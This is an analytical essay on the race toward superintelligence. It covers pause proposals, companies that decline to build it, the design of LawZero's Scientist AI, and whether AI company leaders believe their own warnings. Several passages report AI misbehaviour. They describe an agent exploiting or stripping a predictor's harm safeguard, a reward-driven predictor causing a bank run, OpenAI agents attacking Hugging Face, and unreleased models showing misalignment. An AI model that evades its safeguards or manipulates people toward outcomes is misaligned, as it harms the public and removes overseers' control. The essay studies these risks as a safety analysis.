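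The difficulty of alignment matters most and will be the hardest to measure. Irving debated it in August with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. Yudkowsky said he expected the alignment of superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving indicated strong disagreement, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026). If Yudkowsky is right, a careful company's superintelligence would be about as dangerous as a careless one's, so the careful company would lose almost nothing by stopping and giving up its lead.

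If alignment is easy, careless companies will probably manage it too, and it hardly matters who gets there first. Plan C is most valuable between these extremes, when a few months of concentrated work would make the difference. Alexander's argument therefore depends on alignment being hard enough that careless companies fail but easy enough that careful ones succeed quickly. That could well be true, but it is a narrower claim than that alignment is possible. Irving's position also shows that a person can support a pause without thinking the problem is hopeless.

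Another factual question is whether a stop would last too long. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks society is unlikely to go without AI development for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She also thinks regulating AI too little would do vastly more harm than regulating it too much. Her argument is convincing for society as a whole, which could restart whenever it chose, but a single company that stopped for years might have no money or researchers left to restart with.

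### Taking part in a grave risk

Some critics would object to plan C even if Alexander were right about all the facts, because they believe that some acts are wrong even when they prevent something worse. Philosophers call this view deontological. One way to identify these critics is to ask whether they would still object if a careful company's participation were certain to cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. Anyone who would then accept its participation disagrees with Alexander about the facts.

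The philosopher Bernard Williams published a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it and work faster. Williams thought that an ethics concerned only with results leaves out the important fact that George would be the one doing the work. A safety-minded engineer at an AI company is in much the same position, but superintelligence could threaten all of humanity, unlike George's weapons.

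Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist, but he finds building something that might kill everyone rather evil by deontological standards. In practice, he asks for "a damn good reason" to continue. This is less strict than an outright prohibition because strong enough facts could justify continuing.

Even people who judge actions only by their results have a reason to want a strict rule against helping to build superintelligence. Arguments from results are easy to misuse, especially for someone with a career and a fortune in AI. *What just happened?*, an essay on the AI safety community, criticises people who accepted such arguments about how to make AGI go well while "almost never calling out misuse of those arguments". Someone who follows the rule doesn't have to judge whether their own argument for building superintelligence is sound. But if that argument is correct, following the rule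 makes everyone less safe.

Buterin appeals to a version of the Golden Rule, under which people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company followed plan C, they would all be racing. He also borrows a distinction from one of Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. Logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas a punch hurts as much whoever throws it. Building a dangerous AI first is more like the punch, because a company that is wrong about its own virtue can do it as effectively as one that is right.

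Alexander answered that he too favours bargaining, according to Pace, who quotes part of the reply. He wants a pause that includes governments or, failing that, one among the companies that care most about alignment. He accepts that they might not manage it. But he doesn't think people who have tried and failed to strike a bargain should then press the better side to "unilaterally surrender". Besides his examples of party politics and Ukraine, he compares stopping alone to a country scrapping its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs, and to honest people leaving Twitter to the dishonest.

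The nuclear comparison is a good argument against a permanent stop but a weak one against Irving's pause. A country that gives up its nuclear weapons loses its deterrent, but a company that stops training for three months keeps every model it already has. Its position is closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1985, which stopped testing nuclear weapons but kept the ones it had.

In Pace's version of Alexander's Twitter example, the platform, TwitBook, is so addictive that its users stop eating and drinking, and die. Some worried people build a rival, FaceSpace, which is just as deadly, and plan to make it safe once everyone has joined. Pace asks whether he should join FaceSpace or condemn it as well. His version includes the danger that Alexander's leaves out, but it makes the two platforms equally deadly, while Alexander's whole case is that some companies are safer than others.

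In Pace's last example, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one, and because its own people are "more upstanding" and slightly smarter about safety. He asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn the company. For someone who weighs results, the answer depends on how much smarter about safety the company's people are. For someone who thinks it wrong to build such a device at all, the size of that advantage doesn't matter. Irving's three-month pause would only postpone the decision, since that employee could work on alignment during the pause with a clear conscience but would have to resign when training resumed.

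## Which companies decline to build superintelligence?

A few AI developers say they don't need to pursue superintelligence, and never pursuing it would spare them from having to decide when to stop. Their reasons differ, and some could disappear quickly.

| Organisation | What it builds | Why it isn't pursuing superintelligence | What could change its course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | AI software for businesses | Commercial: customers don't ask for it | Customers who want it |
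| IBM | Software and services for businesses | Sceptical: today's methods won't get there | A technical breakthrough |
| Mistral | AI models for businesses | Partly both, though it now uses AGI as a guide | Its view has already softened |
| LawZero | A predictor with no goals of its own | Precautionary: goal-seeking AI is too dangerous | A safe way to build agents |

Safe Superintelligence and Microsoft don't belong in the table, because both mean to build superintelligence if they can keep it safe.

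### No demand, or no belief

Former Google researchers founded Cohere in 2019. One of them, Nick Frosst, told CNBC that clients in banking and health care ask him about automating payrolls and detecting fraud. "No one has ever asked me about achieving AGI, let alone ASI [artificial superintelligence]," he said, according to Newsio's *Cohere co-founder sees big AI opportunity in enterprise* (2025). In April 2026, he was still arguing for practical products over chasing AGI, on the podcast episode *Cohere Co-Founder Nick Frosst on Enterprise AI and Sovereignty* (2026). Cohere does sell AI agents, so it is declining only the most ambitious version of what its rivals are building.

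*IBM’s CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise* (Morgan, 2025) reports that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, likes generative AI as a business tool but doesn't expect it to become AGI. According to DIGITIMES, he put the chance of reaching AGI with today's language-model technology at 0–1%, unless breakthroughs let it draw on more kinds of knowledge. Since then, an OpenAI model has solved a Millennium Prize problem, and AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. Neither amounts to AGI, but both are good reasons to put the chance above 1%.

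Krishna also has a commercial reason. In May 2026 he argued that AI models must become interchangeable and that value is moving to the platforms that govern and connect them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Arvind Krishna AMA at IBM Think 2026* (2026). If he's right, IBM can profit from whichever company builds the strongest model, so it has no need to join the race and no reason to want it to end.

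Mistral, the French developer, has changed its position the most. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in 2024 that he was a strong atheist and so did not believe in AGI (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*). By January 2026 he was calling AGI "a north star" for making systems better over time, though he still thought no single abstraction could solve a business's problems, according to Global Advisors' *Quote*. In September, Mistral raised €3 billion, partly to train models on a larger scale, according to *Arthur Mensch*, a profile on CEOInterviews.AI.

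Mistral AI's CEO, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed many of the direst predictions about AI as "distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He isn't holding back out of caution, and a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated would have little reason to stop if it became able to build superintelligence.

### A predictor without goals

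LawZero is a non-profit founded because of the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, started it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Canada and Germany have since added C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressure. It is now fairly well insulated from the market, but its government funding leaves it more exposed to pressure from governments.

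Today's chatbots learn to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks both stages can give a model goals that nobody chose, such as preserving itself. His alternative, Scientist AI, would learn only to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a process that goes roughly like this:

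1. Software relabels the training data. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", with a source and date. Only things like measurements, proofs and the output of programs count as facts.
2. The predictor learns to explain the data. When someone has claimed that the Earth is flat, it must also estimate the probability that this is true. It should conclude that a group of people with a false belief explains the posts better than a flat Earth does.
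3. Training scores the predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of data, and never on what happens after it gives an answer.
4. A separate program, the scaffold, asks the predictor questions and does anything that requires action, such as searching or using tools.
5. Before the scaffold releases an answer or acts, the predictor estimates the harm this might cause. If the estimate is too high, the scaffold holds back.

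The third step matters most for safety. If a developer rewarded a predictor whenever its forecasts came true, the predictor could earn a reward by forecasting a bank run and frightening depositors into withdrawing their money. Scientist AI could still predict that publishing such a forecast would cause panic, but its training would not reward it for causing that panic.

In the fifth step, the scaffold compares the odds of harm if it acts with the odds if it does nothing. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. If the predictor puts the chance of a serious outage at 1% without the patch and 5% with it, installing the patch raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of about 5.2. If the limit were a threefold increase, the scaffold would not install the patch.

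Bengio and his team also offer a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their bound is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the data about equally well. C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

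Nobody has measured C or R for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, and that C is small because training never rewards an answer for its consequences. This is plausible for a plot that takes thousands of coordinated lies. They exclude harm from a single honest mistake and from deliberate misuse. They also concede that a predictor might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and they set out requirements for relabelling the data but have no finished method for doing it.

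### Turning the predictor into an agent

The most common objection is that somebody will turn Scientist AI into an agent, which would take only a short program:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal.
3. Discard any that it thinks are too likely to cause harm.
4. Take the most promising action that remains, see what happens, and start again.

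If someone deletes the third line, the system becomes an agent with no safeguard. It pursues whatever goal the user typed in, even though the predictor inside it still has no goals.

Bengio doesn't deny this. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that he should have explained the idea better, and that he plans to build an agent this way himself because the world is demanding agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) confirms that its research is heading in this direction. So LawZero isn't giving up agents for good, or superhuman intelligence. According to its *Research* page, LawZero wants to make an AI highly intelligent while limiting its goals and its means of acting, and a predictor that out-thought every scientist might well count as superintelligent.

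Keeping the third line may not be enough. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, and its errors are independent, an agent that proposed a thousand different harmful actions would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A clever agent would do better by looking for the kinds of action that the predictor misjudges.

Bengio proposes training the agent and the safeguard together, as one network, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the safeguard's errors. The predictor would also estimate how reliable its answers are and reject proposals it was unsure about. This could work for a developer who wants a safe agent, but *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the project will run into the same alignment failures as other agents. The 2026 theorem can't settle whether it will, because it doesn't cover agents built on the predictor.

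Neither answer protects against a user who wants to remove the safeguard. Bengio accepts that someone could remove it, or tell the AI to "fend for yourself", and says this is why the world also needs international agreements. LawZero could keep its model on its own servers, which would make removal harder, but it can't stop others from copying a published method.

LawZero wants to use its predictor to check other companies' agents until it has a safe agent of its own. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Anthropic used Mythos to monitor Mythos, which is odd if the company doesn't fully trust Mythos. A predictor trained differently would be less likely to share Mythos's faults. But if the predictor worked well, it would also make it easier for the frontier companies to continue their work.

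### Tools for one job

Another option is to build AI that does one thing. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and predicts the protein's shape. It can't write text or escape from a data centre. Two of its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on it.

Narrow AI tools weaken the argument that people die each year who could have been saved by superintelligence. If these tools could prevent half of all deaths in the meantime, a year's delay would need to cut extinction risk by only 0.375 percentage points to be justified, instead of the 0.75 calculated earlier.

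Narrow AI tools can still be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals set their drug-discovery software to select for toxicity instead of against it, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Narrow tools also can't do the other jobs a project requires, such as running a clinical trial, so businesses keep asking for general models.

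### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published a call to ban the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. Hardin (2026) explains in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the signatories instead want controllable tools for health, energy and education.

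More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, including five Nobel laureates, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The best-known business signatories, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Virgin's Richard Branson, don't run AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, also signed. He remembered people there saying that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or the public wouldn't let it be built.

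The institute's announcement names no leader of a frontier company. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as Mowshowitz recalls in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, but it didn't require them to give anything up. No AI company appears to have adopted the 2025 statement as policy, and OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba openly pursue what it would prohibit. OpenAI has since said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but it would judge for itself whether control was at risk, whereas the statement leaves the decision to scientists and the public.

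A poll released with the statement found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because people can want more regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing the race.

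Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the statement counterproductive. He argued that enforcing it would take a worldwide authority with dangerous powers, and he didn't see how safety research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone had proved superintelligence safe. Tegmark replied that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz, who signed, said that the statement wouldn't affect ordinary AI, and that people who thought superintelligence was many years away should expect it to change very little for now.

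This reply was stronger in 2025 than today. OpenAI now hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and nobody can tell in advance which training run will lead to superintelligence. A real ban would have to forbid some systems that fall short of superintelligence, and the statement doesn't specify which ones. Ball is right that the statement leaves out the hard part, but a public demand can still be useful before anyone has written the law.

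### What abstaining achieves

Cohere shows that a company can raise money and grow without promising superintelligence. Sacra's *Cohere* estimates that the company's annual recurring revenue rose from $62 million at the end of 2024 to $240 million in 2025, and puts its valuation at $20.5 billion in 2026. In Semafor's *Cohere on the right side of the AI bubble, CEO says*, chief executive Aidan Gomez says the company has avoided the enormous data-centre projects that make investors nervous. But Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, takes in $240 million in less than a day and a half, and there is no evidence yet that a company can become one of the largest without pursuing superintelligence.

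Cohere's example is much weaker evidence of restraint, because Cohere probably couldn't have built superintelligence anyway. The difference can be illustrated with invented percentages. If 10% of companies were willing to forgo superintelligence for safety's sake and always declined to build it, and only 5% of the others declined when they had the means, a frontier company that declined would have about a 69% chance of being one of the willing companies. Among companies without the means, perhaps 90% of the others would also decline, for lack of money, so declining would raise the chance only from 10% to 11%. The same reasoning applies to IBM, which loses nothing by forgoing something it considers nearly impossible.

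Small companies also do little to slow the race by forgoing superintelligence. Cohere had raised $970 million as of 2024, according to Sacra. If its investors had given all of that to Anthropic instead, they would have added less than 1% to the $117 billion Anthropic raised by selling shares. A frontier company that gave up on superintelligence would make a much bigger difference, but its rivals would be eager to hire its researchers and buy the chips it no longer needed.

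In an October 2026 essay for Transformer, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. He acknowledged that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough. Unlike most people who call for resignations, he can offer an alternative, because LawZero is hiring. A researcher who moved there would add to LawZero's staff even if the frontier company found a replacement within weeks.

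Money is a bigger constraint. The Canadian and German grants total a little over US$200 million, about what OpenAI reportedly spends on experiments in two weeks. That may be enough for a predictor that checks other models, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the agent would need about as much computing power as the best existing systems, which his "little nonprofit" can't afford. He says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more. If LawZero gets the money, it will have to decide whether its own agent is safe enough to build, as the companies he wants people to leave do with their systems.

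## Do the companies mean what they say?

Whether outsiders should trust a company to decide whether to pursue superintelligence depends partly on whether its leaders believe their own warnings. Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at roughly 25%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). He is 90–95% certain that his "country of geniuses" will exist within ten years, and his company is trying to build it. Many people who hear both figures conclude that he can't mean the first.

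There are four common explanations for why some leaders warn of catastrophe and keep building. They can overlap, and different people at the same company may fit different ones, but each leads to a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| The warnings are marketing | Leaders stop warning once the warnings cost them sales or bring in regulators |
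| The companies want rules that shut out competitors | They support rules that burden small companies and fight rules that apply only to large ones |
| They are sincere, and their strategy follows from their fears | They accept costly limits when they get nothing in return, and give up the strategy if evidence shows it is making things worse |
| They are sincere, but money and status bend their reasoning | Their judgements keep erring in the same direction, so that hard cases nearly always favour carrying on |

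The last explanation can be true even if nobody is lying. Investors who have spent enormous sums need a return, so a company whose leaders often decide against growth will struggle to stay at the frontier. The people still running frontier companies may believe their reasons for carrying on, because many who stopped believing those reasons have left.

### Did the companies invent the danger?

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects three explanations for why AI companies talk about extinction. The most popular is that they want regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The other two are that they want their products to sound powerful and that they want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism.

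He points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Yann LeCun, have campaigned about the danger since 2023. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

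The leaders' warnings are also older than their companies. Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety as their number grew. He asks for something close to that now, but he had much less to gain from it then. Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI.

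This evidence refutes the claim that companies made the danger up. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they use the danger to sell their products, since a company can use a real danger in its marketing. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, for example, were probably accurate and also good publicity.

But warnings like these are risky marketing. In June 2026, Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. The government lifted its controls after Anthropic added more safeguards. Amodei's warnings have become sharper since then, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were marketing.

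Sam Altman's record fits that explanation somewhat better, because his tone has followed the political climate more closely. He said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he urged the Senate to license AI developers. By 2025 he expected the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable", and told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. In 2026 he began calling for limits again. He may have changed his mind each time for good reasons, but the shifts make his warnings less informative to outsiders.

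### Whom would the rules shut out?

Arthur Mensch of Mistral accuses some large companies of exaggerating the danger to win regulations that keep out smaller rivals. David Sacks makes a similar charge (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He answered the companies' September appeals by saying that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He told them to stop asking the government to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel" and demanding an approval process that would replace product liability.

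Anthropic's delay of a training run is some evidence against this, because a company that only wanted the concessions would have secured them before delaying. But the delay was only six weeks, which is a small sacrifice.

The companies' positions on state bills are a better test of their sincerity. California's SB 1047 would have required safety precautions for very large models, chiefly those that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its milder successor, SB 53, applies in full only to large developers. Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, requires independent audits. The Future of Life Institute has compiled the companies' positions on these bills and on federal preemption, which would stop states from making their own AI laws.

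| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | Federal preemption (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Objected, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No formal position, but asked California to defer to federal and global rules | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | Asked for federal leadership |
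| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Trade group opposed | Supported |
| xAI | Musk supported | No public position | No public position | No public position |

SB 1047 and SB 53 mostly left start-ups alone, so a company that wanted to shut start-ups out would have had little reason to support either bill. That makes Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 hard to explain as an attack on small competitors. Google and Meta fought most of these rules, directly or through trade groups, which looks like ordinary resistance to regulation and doesn't fit the idea that big companies secretly want it.

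Karpf argues for a subtler version of the theory that is still plausible. In this version, Anthropic wants the government to require what Anthropic already does, which would burden it little and its large rivals more. This fairly describes SB 53 and embedded evaluators. But a company that sincerely believed in a practice would also adopt it first and then ask for a law, so the pattern doesn't show which motive came first. Anthropic's support for rules it doesn't yet follow is better evidence of its motives. Amodei has asked for a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before new models help to build their successors, while Anthropic currently waits 14 days.

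Anthropic's critics have two better complaints about its lobbying. The first is that Anthropic supported SB 1047 late, and in a weaker form. It objected to important parts of the bill and helped to reshape it before Amodei concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The second is that, some critics say, its representatives argued in private against making safety frameworks compulsory. That would be damaging if true, but outsiders can't check it because the main public account doesn't identify the meeting.

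Amodei's most specific positions on federal bills concern China. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei wants passed to restrain Chinese developers, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. They would protect Anthropic's sales as well as the American lead that his plan for pacing depends on, so his support for them reveals little about his motives. Whether Altman supports Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would reveal more, because the bill is close to what Altman requested in 2023 and called disastrous two years later.

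### Paying for politicians

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the November essay on shared limits. He also co-founded Leading the Future, a network of political spending groups, with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 to fight "burdensome regulation", in which it includes safety testing before release. OpenAI says it does not itself fund any such group.

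A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stricter rules. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported Amodei's personal gift in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it goes to elections. One gift, announced in February, was $20 million. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI companies, their leaders and their investors at over $180 million before the midterm elections, and objects to the spending on both sides because it drowns out ordinary voters.

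The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42% of it on one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores. He had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature, and Leading the Future set out to defeat him. He lost in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), though he thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. The networks were much less active after that. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Observers told Sledge this was because the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

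Brockman may have changed his mind between June and November, perhaps because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If so, he could easily show it by asking Leading the Future to support the kind of limits he now recommends. Until he does, his spending is better evidence of what he wants from Congress than his essay is. Anthropic's spending matches its public position, but the amount was small for a company that takes in billions of dollars a month.

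### Scoring the promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangers and protect the model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed about three-quarters of the time and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

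The average score was 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because many of them had no sound or image models and passed automatically.

The *AI Safety Index* is a broader and much harsher assessment. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3, 2026.

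| Company | White House commitments (end of 2024) | Index, overall | Index, existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | D+ |
| Google | 77% | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F |

OpenAI can score 83% in one column and a C in the next because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published evidence of doing what it promised, while the index's reviewers judged whether its efforts were good enough. Neither group could see much of what happens inside a company. This seriously limits what the scores can show about sincerity, because a company that cared only about its image would make sure to publish the right documents.

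The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, isn't neutral either. It campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's own statement calling for one. The evidence also predates OpenAI's training pauses and most of Anthropic's recent measures. Even so, both studies put the same three companies ahead of Meta, and the leaders of all three have warned about extinction. Mistral, whose leader dismisses the danger, came last in the index. Companies whose leaders warn of the danger therefore seem to behave somewhat better, though xAI is the clear exception.

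The reviewers were most critical of promises to stop, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement for it.

### The missing 20%

OpenAI made its most specific promise about alignment in July 2023, when it set up a team for aligning superintelligence and said the team would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team never got anything close to that, according to several people who spoke to Fortune (2024). An investigation by The New Yorker, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

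OpenAI had never said how it would count the 20%. One of Fortune's sources said the team didn't know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Only the last fits what the team received. If it got 2% a year for three years, OpenAI would have owed it 14% in the fourth. But OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, and folded its work into other research as the team's co-leader Jan Leike resigned (Fortune, 2024).

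The promise would also have become easier to keep. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and AI companies have expanded greatly since. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, the amount promised would have been less than 1% of the total by July 2026.

This episode is strong evidence against the view that OpenAI's leaders simply acted on their fears. Marketing could explain it, since the announcement helped attract researchers and praise. Motivated reasoning could explain it equally well, because a product team with a launch next month can always make a more urgent case for chips than a team preparing for superintelligence. The researchers who led the alignment team were almost certainly sincere, but they didn't control the budget.

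OpenAI's conduct in 2026 has been better. It now uses a lot of computing power to monitor its agents, though that serves a different purpose. In August, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good time to slow down". A company that only wanted to reassure customers would be very unlikely to volunteer that its models showed misalignment.

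### What the trial revealed

In the spring of 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a profit-seeking company saw some private writing, including Brockman's journal. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reported from the courtroom that Brockman had asked himself in the journal, "What will take me to $1B?", days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

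The entry is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about his own fortune while he helped decide the structure of a charity. It doesn't show that he thought AI was safe, because a person can fear a technology and also hope to get rich from it. Page Hedley, an ethics adviser Amodei had hired at OpenAI, gives a similar account, which Alexander quotes from The New Yorker. Hedley says that when he presented a plan to avert an arms race through a coalition of AI companies, Brockman kept returning to "how do we raise more money?"

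Musk testified that the other founders really wanted a for-profit company in which they owned as many shares as possible. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer answered with a 2017 email in which Musk saw a need to "change course" to keep up with business demands. Musk later founded xAI as a for-profit company. One OpenAI employee testified that Musk called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's plans for AGI.

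The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury did not have to decide what any of the founders believed about the danger, so the verdict doesn't settle that question.

### Company by company

Anthropic's record weakens the marketing explanation most, and the crude version of regulatory capture nearly as much. It doesn't show whether the company is simply sincere or its reasoning is biased. Mowshowitz finds that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and in other cases had little choice. The institute's researchers note that Amodei's warnings have sharpened while the company's promises to act alone have weakened. This is how a company with biased judgement would behave, but also how one would behave if it had sincerely concluded that stopping alone only helps careless rivals.

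Counting the decisions that went each way would help show whether a company's judgement is biased. If it were unbiased and hard decisions were equally likely to favour speed or caution, six in a row would all favour speed only about once in 64 times. Anthropic's decisions haven't been that one-sided. It dropped its promise to stop even if others didn't, but it also let evaluators in and declared that it had met its own threshold for automated research. But its costliest decisions, where money would most affect its judgement, have mostly favoured carrying on.

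OpenAI's record is the most mixed. The missing 20% and Brockman's political spending make it hard to believe that the leadership as a whole is simply sincere, but the training pauses are hard to explain as pure marketing. Regulatory capture explains little before 2026, because until then the company mostly wanted fewer rules. That leaves some mixture of real concern and commercial pressure, which probably differs from one executive to another.

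Google's AI laboratory and its corporate leadership send different messages. Demis Hassabis, who leads the laboratory, has compared AI to nuclear energy and asked for a slower pace. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Hassabis may well be sincere, but Google's lobbying follows Pichai's view. The company plays down the danger and opposes the rules, which doesn't fit the idea that it uses fear as marketing or wants tough regulation.

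Meta's position is less puzzling, because Mark Zuckerberg has rarely warned of catastrophe. In 2024 he described deception by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical risk, and the company's opposition to safety bills is consistent with that view. Meta takes catastrophic risks more seriously in its newer safety framework, but it is too early to know whether its lobbying will change to match.

Musk has warned about AI for years, and he supported SB 1047, which would have covered xAI. This is evidence against the view that his warnings are marketing or an attempt at regulatory capture. But the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is equally strong evidence against the view that his strategy follows from his fears. Money, status or rivalry with Altman could each explain the gap between his warnings and his company's conduct, and the public record isn't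 enough to tell which.

Judging by the public record, the gap between words and actions is even wider at the Chinese developer Z.ai. Its chief executive signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but the company has published no safety framework and received an F for existential safety.

### Would sincerity be enough?

Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but still doesn't want him to set the pace. He thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worry, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

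He applies the same reasoning to embedded evaluators. He argues that if they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work alongside, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that if they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the energy company's fraud.

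Alexander's evidence doesn't answer this argument, because it concerns whether Amodei is sincere, and Karpf has already granted that he is. A sincere leader is still worth having, since he is more likely to stop in a situation that no rule covers. But he would be judging the safety of a company he partly owns, and if that had biased his judgement, he might be among the last to notice.
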